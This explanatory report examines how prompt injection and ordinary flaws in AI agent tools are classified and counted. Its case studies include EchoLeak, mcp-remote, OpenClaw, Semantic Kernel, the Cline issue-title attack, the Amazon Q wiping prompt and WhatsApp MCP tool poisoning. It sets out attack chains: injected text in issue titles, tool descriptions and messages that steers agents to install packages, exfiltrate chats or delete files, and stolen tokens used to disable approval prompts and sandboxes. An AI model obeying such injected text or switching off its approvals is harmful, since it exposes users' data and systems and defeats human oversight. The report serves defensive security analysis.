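EchoLeak received a number because it stole data. Opinions differ on whether the injection alone would have deserved one. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) describes two positions. The first is that only the outcome matters, so a command that leaks sensitive data is a vulnerability whether it passes through a database or an LLM. The second is that attacks on AI are special because they exploit rules a model has learned from data, and it is unclear whether anyone can "patch" such a rule.

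Microsoft treats prompt injection as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact, such as stealing a user's data or acting in the user's name. Its July post describes prompt injection as "not necessarily a vulnerability", on the grounds that people put text into a prompt precisely to influence the output.

Microsoft (2023) announced severity criteria for AI flaws in August of that year. In its published classification, Microsoft rates an injection that steals another user's data or performs privileged actions on that user's behalf as critical if it needs no click and important if it needs one or more. Microsoft does not count extracting a product's system prompt as a vulnerability. Its AI bounty programme pays $12,000 to $30,000 for critical flaws of this kind, $4,000 to $12,000 for important ones and nothing for the two lower grades. For Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft says that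 reports of injections that affect only the attacker typically earn no reward.

These criteria are a reasonable way to decide what to fix first, and EchoLeak meets them easily. Their weakness is that they depend on which routes for getting data out of a product are known today. If Aim had reported only that its email got past the classifier and changed the wording of an answer, the report would probably not have qualified. But attackers could have combined the same technique with any route that someone found later, or that Microsoft created by giving Copilot a new tool.

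Most AI vendors have published no position on prompt injection. Piao and colleagues examined 264 vendors and found that 36 per cent had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18 per cent mentioned AI risks in their disclosure policies. Among policies that took a position, 71 per cent accepted reports of prompt injection and 27 per cent accepted reports of jailbreaks. A researcher who uses "prompt injection" for both may therefore have a report rejected because the vendor considers it a jailbreak.

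### CWE-1427, the type created for prompt injection

MITRE added prompt injection to its catalogue of weaknesses in November 2024. Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian had submitted the entry in June 2024, and a working group on AI contributed to the text. The entry, *CWE-1427*, is titled "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting" and is classified as a type of command injection. It attributes the weakness to the way a program builds its prompts, which leaves the LLM unable to distinguish the user's input from the developer's directions.

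That wording assumes there is a better way to build the prompt. There is in one of the entry's examples, where a program that asks a chatbot to compare two weaknesses can check that the user has typed only two catalogue numbers. An email assistant cannot check email that way. The entry rates removing misleading or dangerous characters from input as highly effective, although an attack like EchoLeak can consist of ordinary English sentences. Another example adds an instruction never to reveal a secret and describes the risk as "significantly mitigated". But the entry also says that confirming this requires thorough testing and continuous monitoring, and it recommends keeping secrets out of the prompt.

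According to a note for people who assign types to CVE records, the root cause might be a different weakness when a program builds prompts from third-party sources that it should not have trusted, as may happen in indirect prompt injection. The type therefore fits cases where a user overrides a chatbot better than cases where an outsider sends an email.

Microsoft did not use it for EchoLeak. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a Spanish copy of the record, lists the flaw under CWE-77, command injection. Microsoft's record now uses CWE-74, which covers injection of every kind.

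### Reports that vendors accepted, declined or redefined

The clearest cases of companies accepting a prompt injection as a vulnerability involve one person's data reaching another. In February 2025 GitLab, which makes software for managing code, published CVE-2024-3303 for a prompt injection that could expose the contents of a private issue, a confidential entry in a project's list of tasks and bugs. GCVE's *CWE-1427* lists the fixed versions because GitLab's customers can run the software themselves and need to know which version to install.

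Vendors disagree more when the hostile text is in a project that a programmer has chosen to open. In July 2025 Tenable tried to report that a file name could carry an injection into GitHub Copilot Chat, a programming assistant. GitHub insisted on a reporting portal that Tenable could not use, and Tenable did not find another channel, through GitHub's owner Microsoft, until 6 August. The reply was that this was not a security issue because Workspace Trust, a feature that lets programmers mark a folder as trusted, should prevent the attack (Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*). Yet that October, a file name injection in Windsurf, an AI code editor, received the number CVE-2025-36730 (*CWE-1427*, an index of such records).

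The argument for declining is that someone who trusts a folder has already accepted the risk of running its code. But a programmer may trust a project enough to work on it without expecting the assistant to follow instructions in a file name. The makers of Eclipse Theia, a platform for building code editors, treated a related problem as a vulnerability in June 2026. Theia automatically loaded prompt templates from any project a user opened, so a malicious project could rewrite the AI agent's system prompt. Version 1.71.0 fixed this, according to GCVE.

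In January 2026, Microsoft patched Reprompt, an attack on Copilot Personal found by the security company Varonis. One click on a link let an attacker take over a user's session and extract data, as TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reported. Around the same time, Microsoft closed the cases on four other Copilot problems reported by the engineer John Russell, because they "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities", according to HackingPassion. They included a leak of the system prompt through prompt injection, the execution of commands in Copilot's sandbox and a way around the limits on file uploads. Russell regarded them as security flaws. According to TecnetOne, the resulting argument was over whether such behaviour is a threat or a known limitation of LLMs.

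Reprompt took data from a victim, whereas Microsoft's criteria expressly exclude the leak of a system prompt. The sandbox case is harder to judge because commands that stay inside a user's own sandbox harm nobody else, but ReLeak later showed that data could sometimes get out of Copilot's sandbox.

Some vendors accept a report but define the flaw as the part they can repair. Amazon's record CVE-2026-18733, from August 2026, describes a prompt injection that bypasses the consent check on a tool for running shell commands. Customers could fix this by installing version 0.8.0 of the affected package, Strands Agents Tools (GCVE). Microsoft similarly titled its EchoLeak record an "information disclosure vulnerability". Defining the flaw this way gives engineers a definite task, but the vendor can close the record while the model remains as easy to mislead as before.

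### Why the public count is low

A search of CVE records for prompt injection returns few results. GCVE listed 19 under CWE-1427 in August 2026, and vuln.today's *CWE-1427* listed 17 in November. One of the 17 is a flaw in Johnson Controls building-control software that lets someone who already has high privileges substitute a file, which is not prompt injection. None of the 17 has a critical score, because EchoLeak is filed under a different category.

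Searching the descriptions does not reliably identify prompt injections. Microsoft uses the term "AI command injection" to describe both EchoLeak and a March 2026 Copilot flaw with a score of 7.1, whose description is reproduced in STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133* (2026). An October 2025 record has the same title and score (9.3) as EchoLeak's, but its description says only "command injection" and does not mention AI, so a reader cannot tell from it whether the attack used a prompt (STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025)).

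Private reports give a different impression. HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies, recorded a 540 per cent rise in prompt injection findings in 2025, according to tianpan.co's *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty* (2026). Part of the rise must come from people looking harder, since the number of programmes covering AI grew by 270 per cent. Microsoft said in a July 2025 post that indirect prompt injection was one of the most widely used techniques in the AI vulnerability reports it receives.

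Part of this gap exists because vendors decline reports that don't meet their criteria, and a declined report normally produces no CVE record. Another part exists because vendors fix some flaws on their own servers. They then have no update to announce, so a CVE number is useful mainly as a public record.

The count can also be too high, because vendors assign numbers to particular routes, so one susceptible model can lead to several. Microsoft's Copilot products received another number in 2026 for CoSnitch, a chain of flaws with a score of 8.8 (Cybersecurity Advisors Network's *Week 35* (2026)). In one part of CoSnitch, a web page planted instructions in Copilot's permanent memory when a user asked for a summary, and the instructions remained after a change of password (TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*). The number of CVEs depends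 on how many routes researchers find and how vendors classify them, so it is a poor measure of how prompt injection compares with ordinary software flaws.

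## Ordinary software flaws in agent tools: mcp-remote and OpenClaw

AI agents run on ordinary software, and an attacker who finds a flaw in it may not need to mislead the model. Two such flaws, one in the connector mcp-remote and one in the personal agent OpenClaw, let outsiders run commands on a user's computer.

### mcp-remote: a login address that ran as a command

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools and data sources. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as a database search, and an MCP client is the AI application that uses them. At first, clients such as Claude Desktop could connect only to servers running on the user's own computer. mcp-remote passes messages between such a client and a server on the internet.

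To use mcp-remote, a user adds the server's address to the client's settings file. When the client next starts, mcp-remote contacts the server. If the server requires a login, it sends the address of its login page, and mcp-remote opens that address in the user's browser.

*Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025), by the security company JFrog, reports that mcp-remote also accepted text that was not a web address. (RCE stands for remote code execution, which means running commands on someone else's computer.) mcp-remote passed the text to a helper package, which on Windows put it into a command for PowerShell, a Windows command line. PowerShell evaluates certain expressions inside a command before running it, so a hostile server could hide its own command in the text. On macOS and Linux, the helper doesn't use a command line this way, and JFrog could start programs but had little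 control over the options passed to them.

This happens while the client is still connecting, so the model is not involved. The victim only has to run an affected version, from 0.0.5 to 0.1.15, and connect to a server that the attacker controls. An attacker on the same local network could also take over an unencrypted connection to a legitimate server.

JFrog gave the flaw, CVE-2025-6514, a severity score of 9.6 (critical). MITRE's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025) includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA. CISA knew of no exploitation on the day of publication but rated the technical impact as total. BeyondMachines, a security news site, reported more than 437,000 downloads of mcp-remote. Far fewer people were probably at risk, because one person can download a package many times and many users connect only to servers they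 trust.

Version 0.1.16 fixed the flaw. A computer can hold several copies of mcp-remote, so to confirm the fix, a defender needs to check which version the client starts. Dependency scanners can do this automatically by comparing installed packages with lists of known flaws. GitLab's *CVE-2025-6514* (2025) is an entry in one such list. On a test machine, a defender can also repeat JFrog's harmless demonstration, in which a test server made mcp-remote open the Windows calculator. The calculator should not open if the update is installed.

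### OpenClaw: a link that gave away the token

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and message through apps such as WhatsApp. Its central program, the gateway, passes requests between the messaging apps, the model and the computer's command line. The owner manages the gateway through a web page called the Control UI. The browser stores a secret token that proves to the gateway that the owner has logged in.

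A link to the Control UI could include the address of a gateway. depthfirst, one of the two security companies that found the flaw, traced that address through three files in *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026). Code in the first file saved the address without checking it, code in the second immediately connected to it, and code in the third sent the token as part of the connection. Each step was safe in isolation, according to depthfirst, but together they sent the token to any server named in a link that the owner clicked.

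Most owners set up the gateway to accept connections only from the same computer, so an attacker elsewhere couldn't use the token directly. Browsers normally stop a website from communicating freely with programs on a visitor's computer, but they don't apply this rule to WebSockets, a type of connection that stays open in both directions. The receiving program has to check which site is connecting. The gateway's second flaw was that it didn't, so a hostile page could reach it through the victim's own browser. The fake click on Claude for Chrome also worked because ordinary code failed to check who was making a request.

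The token carried administrator rights, which depthfirst used to turn off the prompts that ask the owner to approve dangerous commands, make commands run on the computer itself instead of in an isolated container, and then run a command. OpenClaw had these safeguards in case the agent misbehaved, but anyone with the token could change their settings.

The other company, Ethiack, found the flaw on 26 January 2026 with an AI agent built to test security. The agent took about 1 hour and 40 minutes, according to *One-click RCE on OpenClaw in under 2 hours* (Branquinho, 2026). In the last step of Ethiack's version of the attack, the attacker sends OpenClaw a message asking it to run the commands. This isn't prompt injection, because the message comes from an account with the owner's rights, so even a model that perfectly separated trusted from untrusted text would obey it.

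The attack needed a version older than 2026.1.29, an owner who had logged in to the Control UI, and one visit to a hostile page. MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) gives the flaw a score of 8.8 (high). Its CVSS ratings match those for mcp-remote, except that JFrog judged the damage from the mcp-remote flaw to spread beyond the vulnerable component, as Microsoft did for EchoLeak. The difference between mcp-remote's 9.6 and OpenClaw's 8.8 is therefore weak evidence of which flaw was more dangerous.

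Estimates of how many people were exposed vary widely. depthfirst wrote of over 100,000 developers, while OX Security's *One Step Away From a Massive Data Breach* estimated 300,000 to 400,000 users from download counts. BeyondMachines' *Massive Exposure of OpenClaw AI Agents Leaves 40,000 Instances Vulnerable* instead counted gateways that anyone on the internet could reach, and found over 40,000, with about 15,200 open to remote code execution. *ASTELD* (2026), a later paper on classifying agents, cites more than 500,000 reachable gateways but a similar number, over 15,000, that attackers could exploit by known methods. Neither gateway count measures exposure to this flaw, which also worked on gateways hidden from the internet.

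The maintainers fixed the code on 28 January, two days after Ethiack's report. The Control UI now asks the owner to confirm a new gateway address, according to OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026), a copy of the maintainers' advisory. A defender can test this by opening a link that names a harmless test gateway and checking that the UI does not connect before the owner confirms.

The update does not undo an earlier theft, so depthfirst advises owners to replace any token that may have leaked. It also makes sense to check that the approval prompts and the container are still switched on. The update did not remove every similar mistake. In March 2026 the maintainers disclosed that OpenClaw's macOS app had been putting the gateway's token and password into a web address (GitLab's *GHSA-rchv-x836-w7xp* (2026)).

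### Five differences from prompt injection

| | mcp-remote | OpenClaw | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must the attacker know? | How to get a user of an affected version to connect to a hostile server | How to get a logged-in owner to open a hostile page | What the agent reads, what it can do and what wording works |
| Does the attack repeat reliably? | Yes, on the same version and operating system | Yes, on an affected version with the same settings | Often not |
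| Can a scanner find the fault? | Yes, from the version number | Yes, from the version number | It can find some routes in, but not predict the model's response |
| Does an update end it? | Yes | Yes, but a stolen token may still work | It can close a route or make success rarer |
| What privileges does the attacker gain? | Commands on the user's computer | Control of the gateway, then commands on the computer | Whatever the agent's tools and permissions allow |

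Difficulty varies within both kinds of attack, so the first row does not show that either is easier in general. Finding the two software flaws required understanding the code, but Ethiack published a working exploit that later attackers could copy. Some prompt injections need only a sentence hidden in a CV, while EchoLeak took three months of reverse engineering.

A reliable exploit helps attackers, but defenders can also use it to test a fix. If JFrog's demonstration fails once on a correctly configured test machine, that is good evidence that the update worked. A failed prompt injection is much weaker evidence of a fix, because the same text may work on the next attempt.

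The scanners in the table find only flaws that someone has already reported. To find new ones, a scanner has to search the source code, and standard scanners do this poorly for agents. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them on the code behind 217 OpenClaw advisories. Semgrep detected 22 per cent of the flaws and CodeQL 14 per cent, even though the test was lenient and counted any warning in a file that the fix later changed. The scanners' standard rules look for patterns typical of web applications, whereas an agent has unusual parts, such as the code that loads new skills or turns a model's output into a command.

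The researchers then wrote scanner rules for agents, using only earlier advisories. Detection rose to 67 per cent for Semgrep and 75 per cent for CodeQL. But when they ran the new rules on the current version of OpenClaw, only six of the 50 warnings they checked by hand were real problems. Some of the rules look for places where outside text enters a prompt, so a code scanner can also help with prompt injection, though it can't determine whether the model will obey that text.

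The last row depends on how the developer built the agent. An injected instruction can act only through the agent's tools and has to get past any approval prompts. EchoLeak could take data that Copilot had retrieved, but it could not start a program on the employee's computer. But if an agent has an unrestricted command line and needs no approval, an injection can do as much damage as either software flaw.

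### When injected text reaches a flaw in the code

An injection can run commands even through an agent with no command line if one of the agent's tools has a flaw that allows it. On 7 May 2026, Microsoft (2026) described two such flaws in Semantic Kernel, its open-source framework for building agents. Developers build their own products on the framework's code, so one mistake in it can affect many agents.

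Microsoft's researchers demonstrated the first flaw, CVE-2026-26030, on an agent that finds hotels. When a user asked for hotels in Paris, the model called a search tool with the city's name. The framework then put that name into a line of Python code and ran the line to filter the hotels. This was the same mistake as in the unsafe login form, except that the attacker's text ran as Python instead of SQL.

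Semantic Kernel's developers had foreseen the danger and added a check that rejected code containing certain dangerous names, but the researchers got around it with names it didn't block. One prompt was enough to open the calculator on the computer running the agent, and the model only had to pass on the attacker's text as the name of a city. The attack required a way to influence the agent's input and a search tool that used the framework's in-memory store with its default filter.

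The second flaw, CVE-2026-25592, involved a sandbox, an isolated cloud environment where agents could run code safely. Helper functions on the agent's computer moved files in and out of it. In the version for .NET, Microsoft's programming platform, someone had accidentally marked the download function as a tool for the model, so the model could choose where on the computer to save a file. An injected prompt could make the agent write a script inside the sandbox and save it to the folder of programs that Windows starts at login.

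The patches removed these routes from text to commands. Since version 1.39.4, the Python package still builds its filter as code but accepts only approved kinds of expression and approved functions, which is safer than trying to list everything dangerous. In version 1.71.0 for .NET, the model can no longer call the download function, and when a developer's own code calls it, the function checks the destination. A related upload function had let an injected prompt copy private files, such as login keys, into the sandbox. Microsoft added protections for that function, but developers have to turn them on.

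The patch did not change the model's behaviour, so an attacker may still be able to make the hotel agent search for the wrong city or misuse another tool. Microsoft warns that "your LLM is not a security boundary" and advises developers to treat any tool argument the model can influence as if an attacker had written it.

Someone may also have exploited the flaw before the update. Microsoft recommends working out when a vulnerable version was running and searching the records from that period for suspicious activity, such as the agent's process opening a command line or making unexpected connections.

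Microsoft says that the model "isn't the issue" because it was doing what its designers intended. Microsoft is right to focus on fixing the code, which is the better defence because it works even when the model fails to recognise an attack. But the explanation is incomplete, because a model that never followed outside instructions would also have stopped the attack if the hostile text had come from a web page.

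Anthropic made a similar mistake in its MCP server for Git, a program that tracks changes to code. The server put arguments into Git commands without checking them. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) points out that an attacker could supply a harmful argument either by controlling the client or by injecting a prompt. The same flaw can therefore be exploited with or without prompt injection, which makes such cases hard to count.

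### How often each kind appears in vulnerability records

Researchers have sorted published flaws in several ways. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) sorted OpenClaw's advisories by the part of the system at fault. He and colleagues sorted MCP flaws by the type of coding error. In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026), five researchers traced whether each attack needed a model to work. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026), two people labeled advisories with OWASP's categories of LLM risk, with more than one label allowed.

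| Study | Sample | Ordinary flaws | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suwansathit and colleagues | 470 OpenClaw advisories, January to April 2026 | 67% in the gateway, messaging channels and command checks | 2.3% in the text the model processes |
| He and colleagues | 24 MCP flaws, selected from 119 CVE records up to February 2026 | 67% command injection, path traversal or remote code execution | Not a category |
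| Ma and colleagues | 116 LLM-related flaws, selected from 2,888 in 230 open-source components | 65% work without a model | 35% need a model, usually after prompt injection or similar input |
| Shifat and colleagues | 100 GitHub advisories, January 2025 to January 2026 | Most match established types of code weakness | 18% |

The shares differ partly because the studies used different samples. Ma and colleagues collected every flaw in components that LLM developers use, and most had nothing to do with LLMs. Only 41 of the 2,888 flaws (1.4 per cent) need a model to exploit. The proportion was similar in the team's earlier dataset, at 11 of 1,229. The MCP study is too small for its percentages to mean much, but it found that attackers could exploit the servers' coding errors without a model.

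OpenClaw has only 11 advisories for prompt injection, partly because advisories describe particular problems that a programmer can correct, such as code that copied a Slack channel's description into the system prompt. A model's general tendency to follow outside text does not produce a new advisory each time someone exploits it. Suwansathit and colleagues consider the category important despite its size, because a misled model can request something harmful that the agent's rules allow.

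Ordinary flaws can also let an attacker give an agent instructions without prompt injection. In 13 of the OpenClaw advisories, the agent decided whose messages to accept by checking a name that the sender could change. On the chat service Nextcloud Talk, for example, a stranger could adopt the display name "alice" and give instructions to an agent that was supposed to accept them only from Alice. The fix was to check the permanent account identifier instead.

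Prompt injection in these records usually appears together with another problem. Of the 18 advisories that Shifat and colleagues labelled as prompt injection, 13 also involved unsafe handling of the model's output or an agent with too much authority. Ma and colleagues traced 41 flaws to a model. In the largest group, with 20 flaws, a program ran code or expressions the model had produced. Just over half of the 41 were critical. Severity scores for prompt injection in open-source software may therefore largely reflect the code that the injection reaches.

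Shifat and colleagues labeled 44 of their 100 advisories "supply chain". They applied the label to flaws in third-party components, including services with no login check, so it does not mean that someone had poisoned 44 packages. All four studies rely on public records, mostly of open-source software, so they provide little evidence about commercial assistants such as Microsoft 365 Copilot.

Most academic research on the security of agents deals with attacks through the model's input, such as prompt injection and jailbreaks. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 and found that 66 per cent dealt mainly with these attacks and 4.7 per cent with flaws in how agents act, such as code injection and escapes from a sandbox. The review calls this balance "misaligned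 with real-world risk". But it covered only papers about agents, so it left out decades of work on the same coding errors in other software. Prompt injection may also deserve more research than its share of advisories suggests, because developers already know how to prevent most of the ordinary flaws.

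## Attacks that combine both: Cline and Amazon Q

Two attacks on AI coding assistants combined a malicious prompt with weaknesses in how the companies built and published their software. At Cline, in early 2026, the prompt gave the attacker a way to get a publishing credential. At Amazon, in July 2025, the attacker stole a credential and used it to ship a malicious prompt to customers.

### Cline: from an issue title to an unauthorised release

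Cline is an open-source coding assistant with about 5 million installations. Its developers host the code on GitHub, where anyone can open an "issue" to report a problem. On 21 December 2025 they added an agent, built on Anthropic's Claude, to examine and respond to each new issue. The agent could run shell commands, and its prompt included the issue's title. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) calls this "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

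The security researcher Adnan Khan noticed the problem within days. Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, describes how a single issue could give an outsider control of Cline's releases:

1. The title tells the agent to install a helper package. The package's installation script runs the attacker's code before the model can inspect it.
2. The code fills the repository's cache, a store of files that its automated jobs share, with more than 10 GB of junk. GitHub deletes older entries to make room, and the code puts altered files in their place.
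3. At about 2 am UTC, the job that publishes Cline's nightly test version loads the altered files. They run inside that job and copy its publishing tokens.
4. The attacker publishes a release in Cline's name. The nightly tokens work for ordinary releases too, because the registries tie a token to a publisher or a package and not to one version.

The agent had no permission to change Cline's code, but this didn't help, because any job in a repository can write to the cache.

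Khan tested only the first step, using a copy of the repository. Claude ran the command in every attempt. The cache technique had worked in Khan's earlier research on other projects. Khan reported the problem on 1 January, sent several reminders without getting a substantive answer, and published on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes.

By then someone had already used the method. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) reports a hostile issue, found in a public archive of GitHub activity, that was dated 28 January, twelve days before Khan's post. The issue's author had copied the wording from Khan's test repository, which was public at the time. Between 31 January and 3 February, Cline's nightly job failed in a way that Khan recognised as a sign of cache poisoning. On 10 February an anonymous sender told Khan that they had working Cline credentials.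 Khan passed this on, and Cline replied that it had replaced them all, but it had deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry that distributes its command-line tool. The token that still worked did not appear on npm's management page.

At 3:26 am Pacific time on 17 February, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool. The only functional change was a script that also installed OpenClaw. About eight hours later, Cline published a clean version and revoked the token. Bargury infers that the same person posted the January issue and published the February release, and that this person was probably a bug hunter, because the account behind the issue had just tested a repository that another company had opened to bug hunters. Cline says only that "a third party" used the token.

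The security company StepSecurity put the number of downloads at roughly 4,000, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) repeats a headline that counts each download as a separate machine, but some may have been repeat downloads or automated builds. The attack did not affect the extensions for code editors.

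Cline rated the effect on users as low because OpenClaw is a legitimate program and nobody took any data. Bargury objected to that rating. The disagreement is over whether to judge the attack by the harm it did, which was small, or by the harm it could have done, since the attacker's token could have delivered any program to the same users.

### Amazon Q: from a stolen token to a destructive prompt

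Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant from AWS, Amazon's cloud division. Its extension for the code editor VS Code had nearly one million installations, according to *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (Toulas, 2025).

The attack started in CodeBuild, an AWS service that compiles and tests software. CodeBuild can automatically build pull requests, which are changes proposed by outsiders, and this can involve running the proposed code. AWS (2025) found that an attacker had used this to read a GitHub token from the build computer's memory. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) acknowledges that the token had broader permissions than it needed and that its holder could change the extension's code.

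Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* traces what happened next through GitHub's records. On 13 July the attacker put the malicious prompt in a backup file. Twenty minutes later, the attacker changed the packaging script on the main branch to fetch that file only when building a version for customers, so that tests would not reveal it. Amazon released the result as version 1.84.0 on 17 July. On a customer's computer, the extension was supposed to start Amazon Q's command-line agent with all approvals turned off and tell it to delete the customer's files and cloud resources.

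AWS says that a syntax error prevented this. The error may have been deliberate, because the hacker told 404 Media that the aim was to expose Amazon's "security theater" (*Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*). Amazon removed the code and released version 1.85.0 about 31 hours after the bad version, 1.84.0. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Hacker Injects Destructive Commands into Amazon Q AI Coding Assistant* (2025) describes nearly a million users as exposed, but the figure of one million installations covers every version of the extension, and AWS's bulletin gives no number for 1.84.0.

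In the hacker's simpler version, Amazon handed over administrator access "on a silver platter" after a pull request in late June. Advisor Perspectives' *Amazon’s AI Coding Revealed a Dirty Little Secret* (2025) reported that Amazon had approved the request without spotting the malicious commands. Zenity Labs found no activity in the repository by the hacker's account that June. AWS's explanation fits the records better, because someone with a stolen token that allows changes does not need an employee to approve a request. The attacker could still have obtained the token through a pull request from another account.

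AWS's account of the harm changed. On 23 July, it wrote that someone had tried to modify the code and that users were not affected. Two days later, it confirmed that customers had received the malicious code. Corey Quinn, an AWS specialist quoted by The Stack, doubted that Amazon could rule out damage, because the prompt told the agent to record its deletions only on the victim's computer. His objection matters less if AWS is right that the syntax error would have stopped the code on every computer. But The Stack also reported that the faulty prompt could be seen running on customers' machines, which is hard to reconcile with AWS's explanation.

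AWS revoked the token, withdrew version 1.84.0 and made it harder to read memory during builds. It also advised customers to prevent automatic builds of strangers' pull requests, for example with a filter that admits only trusted users. Filters in four of AWS's own repositories had used imprecise patterns to recognise trusted users (AWS's *Unanchored ACCOUNT_ID webhook filters for CodeBuild* (2026)). The security company Wiz reported in August 2025 that this weakness could have let an outsider take over AWS repositories, and AWS fixed it in September, according to The Hacker News (2026).

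### Where a control would have broken each chain

| Case | Step | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Cline | A stranger's issue title starts the agent | Run the agent only for trusted contributors |
| Cline | The agent installs a package | Narrower permissions: reading files but no shell |
| Cline | Altered files run in the nightly job | Separate build jobs: no shared cache in jobs that hold credentials |
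| Cline | The nightly job exposes tokens for ordinary releases | A separate publisher and package for nightly versions |
| Cline | A token copied earlier still works on 17 February | Short-lived credentials |
| Amazon Q | A stranger's code runs on a computer that holds a token | Separate build jobs: no credentials where outside code runs |
| Amazon Q | The token allows changes to the code | Narrower permissions: a read-only token |
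| Amazon Q | The attacker changes the main branch | Mandatory review of every change |
| Amazon Q | The release includes a file from elsewhere | Build releases only from reviewed files |

Cline has since adopted several of these controls. It no longer uses the cache in jobs with publishing credentials, and it has replaced its permanent npm token with credentials that GitHub issues for each run.

Short-lived credentials would have prevented the February release, which relied on an old token. They would not have been enough on their own, because code running inside the nightly job could still have published something while that job's credential was valid. Separating the jobs addresses this at an earlier step in the attack. Removing the agent's shell access would have been simpler still. An issue title could then have made the agent write a misleading reply, but not run a program.

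Code review might have been less dependable at Amazon than the table suggests. The attacker gave the change to the packaging script the same description as another developer's harmless change, and the prompt was in a different file. To catch the attack, a reviewer would have had to question why a packaging script was downloading anything.

Cline also had a chance to prevent the attack without any of these measures. Khan's report arrived 27 days before the hostile issue.

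### A tool description that carried the instruction

A demonstration from April 2025 is harder to classify. The security company Invariant Labs showed that an MCP server could attack an agent through a tool's description. Agents load these descriptions into the model's context so that the model knows what each tool does. Invariant Labs had introduced the name "tool poisoning attacks" a few days earlier in its *MCP Security Notification* (2025).

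In Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), the victim's agent was connected to a legitimate WhatsApp server and a server run by the attacker. The attacker's server offered a fact-of-the-day tool, whose description was harmless when the user approved it. The next time the server started, the description contained instructions for the agent to redirect any outgoing WhatsApp message to the attacker's number and add the user's chat history.

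The agent never had to use the tool, because having the tool's description in its context was enough. Isolating the server's code wouldn't have helped, though isolation might limit the damage from a program that exploits a flaw like the one in mcp-remote. The user still had to confirm the message, but the confirmation window showed an innocent greeting, with the stolen text far to the right where few people would scroll.

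Invariant Labs then repeated the attack without a hostile server by sending the victim a WhatsApp message containing similar instructions. This was somewhat harder, and the researchers had to make their text look like the end of a message record. They obtained the user's contacts rather than the chat history, as in the first experiment. They suggested that models may give tool results less authority than tool descriptions.

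The second experiment is ordinary indirect prompt injection. The first also resembles a supply-chain attack, because the user installed a component that changed after approval. Training a model to distrust outside text is an awkward defence here, because an agent must follow tool descriptions to some extent to use the tools. A program that stores each approved description and requires the user's approval again when it changes would have exposed this attack. It would not expose an attack in which the first description was malicious and the user didn't notice.

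Invariant Labs ran both experiments itself, so they show what was possible, not what criminals had done. MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI therefore lists the company's work on poisoned tools as an exercise, with no CVE number (copied in PromptRiskDB's *Data Exfiltration via Remote Poisoned MCP Tool*). A WhatsApp MCP server later received one, CVE-2026-46555, but for an ordinary flaw. Its local interface had no login check, so other programs on the computer could send messages through it (OSV's *WhatsApp MCP*).

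### Prompt injection or supply-chain attack?

A model that never followed instructions in untrusted text would have stopped the Cline attack at the issue title. It would not have stopped the Amazon Q attack, because the malicious prompt reached the agent as a command from Amazon's own extension, just as a user's request would. The attacker could also have left out the AI and put deletion commands directly into the extension. Matt Moore of the security company Chainguard told The Stack that AI "wasn't the problem" in the attack.

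"Supply-chain attack" is therefore the better single label for Amazon Q. Cline needs both labels, because prompt injection explains how the attacker got in and the supply chain explains how the result reached users. Many databases allow only one main label, and their choice affects the count:

| What the database counts | Cline | Amazon Q | Prompt injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the attacker got in | Prompt injection | Stolen token | 1 |
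| How the attack reached users | Altered package | Altered extension | 0 |
| Any step with a malicious prompt | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| The title of the official record | Unauthorised publication | Malicious script | 0 |

Published records follow all of these rules. OSV has two entries for the Cline incident, *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026) and *Malicious code in cline (npm)* (2026). Counting these records would give two supply-chain attacks and no prompt injection.

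Sources classify the Amazon Q attack differently. It is recorded as CVE-2025-8217, with a medium severity score of 5.1 and a weakness type of embedded malicious code (RedGem's *Inert Malicious script injected into Amazon Q Developer Visual Studio Code* (2025)). A catalogue of supply-chain attacks, isotope13's *Malicious script injected into Amazon Q Developer for Visual Studio*, lists the cause as compromised credentials and the impact as none. The OECD summary describes the attack as an injection of malicious prompts. MITRE's version, copied in PromptRiskDB's *Code to Deploy Destructive AI Agent Discovered in Amazon Q VS Code*, includes both the misuse of the token and prompt injection, which is the sixth of its seven steps.

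Classification choices can affect rankings. For its 2026 list of LLM risks, OWASP used software classifiers to sort 6,639 incident records by their text, according to ReversingLabs (2026). Cline's advisory begins by describing a compromised token and an altered package, so a classifier that relied on that description would probably label the incident a supply chain attack.

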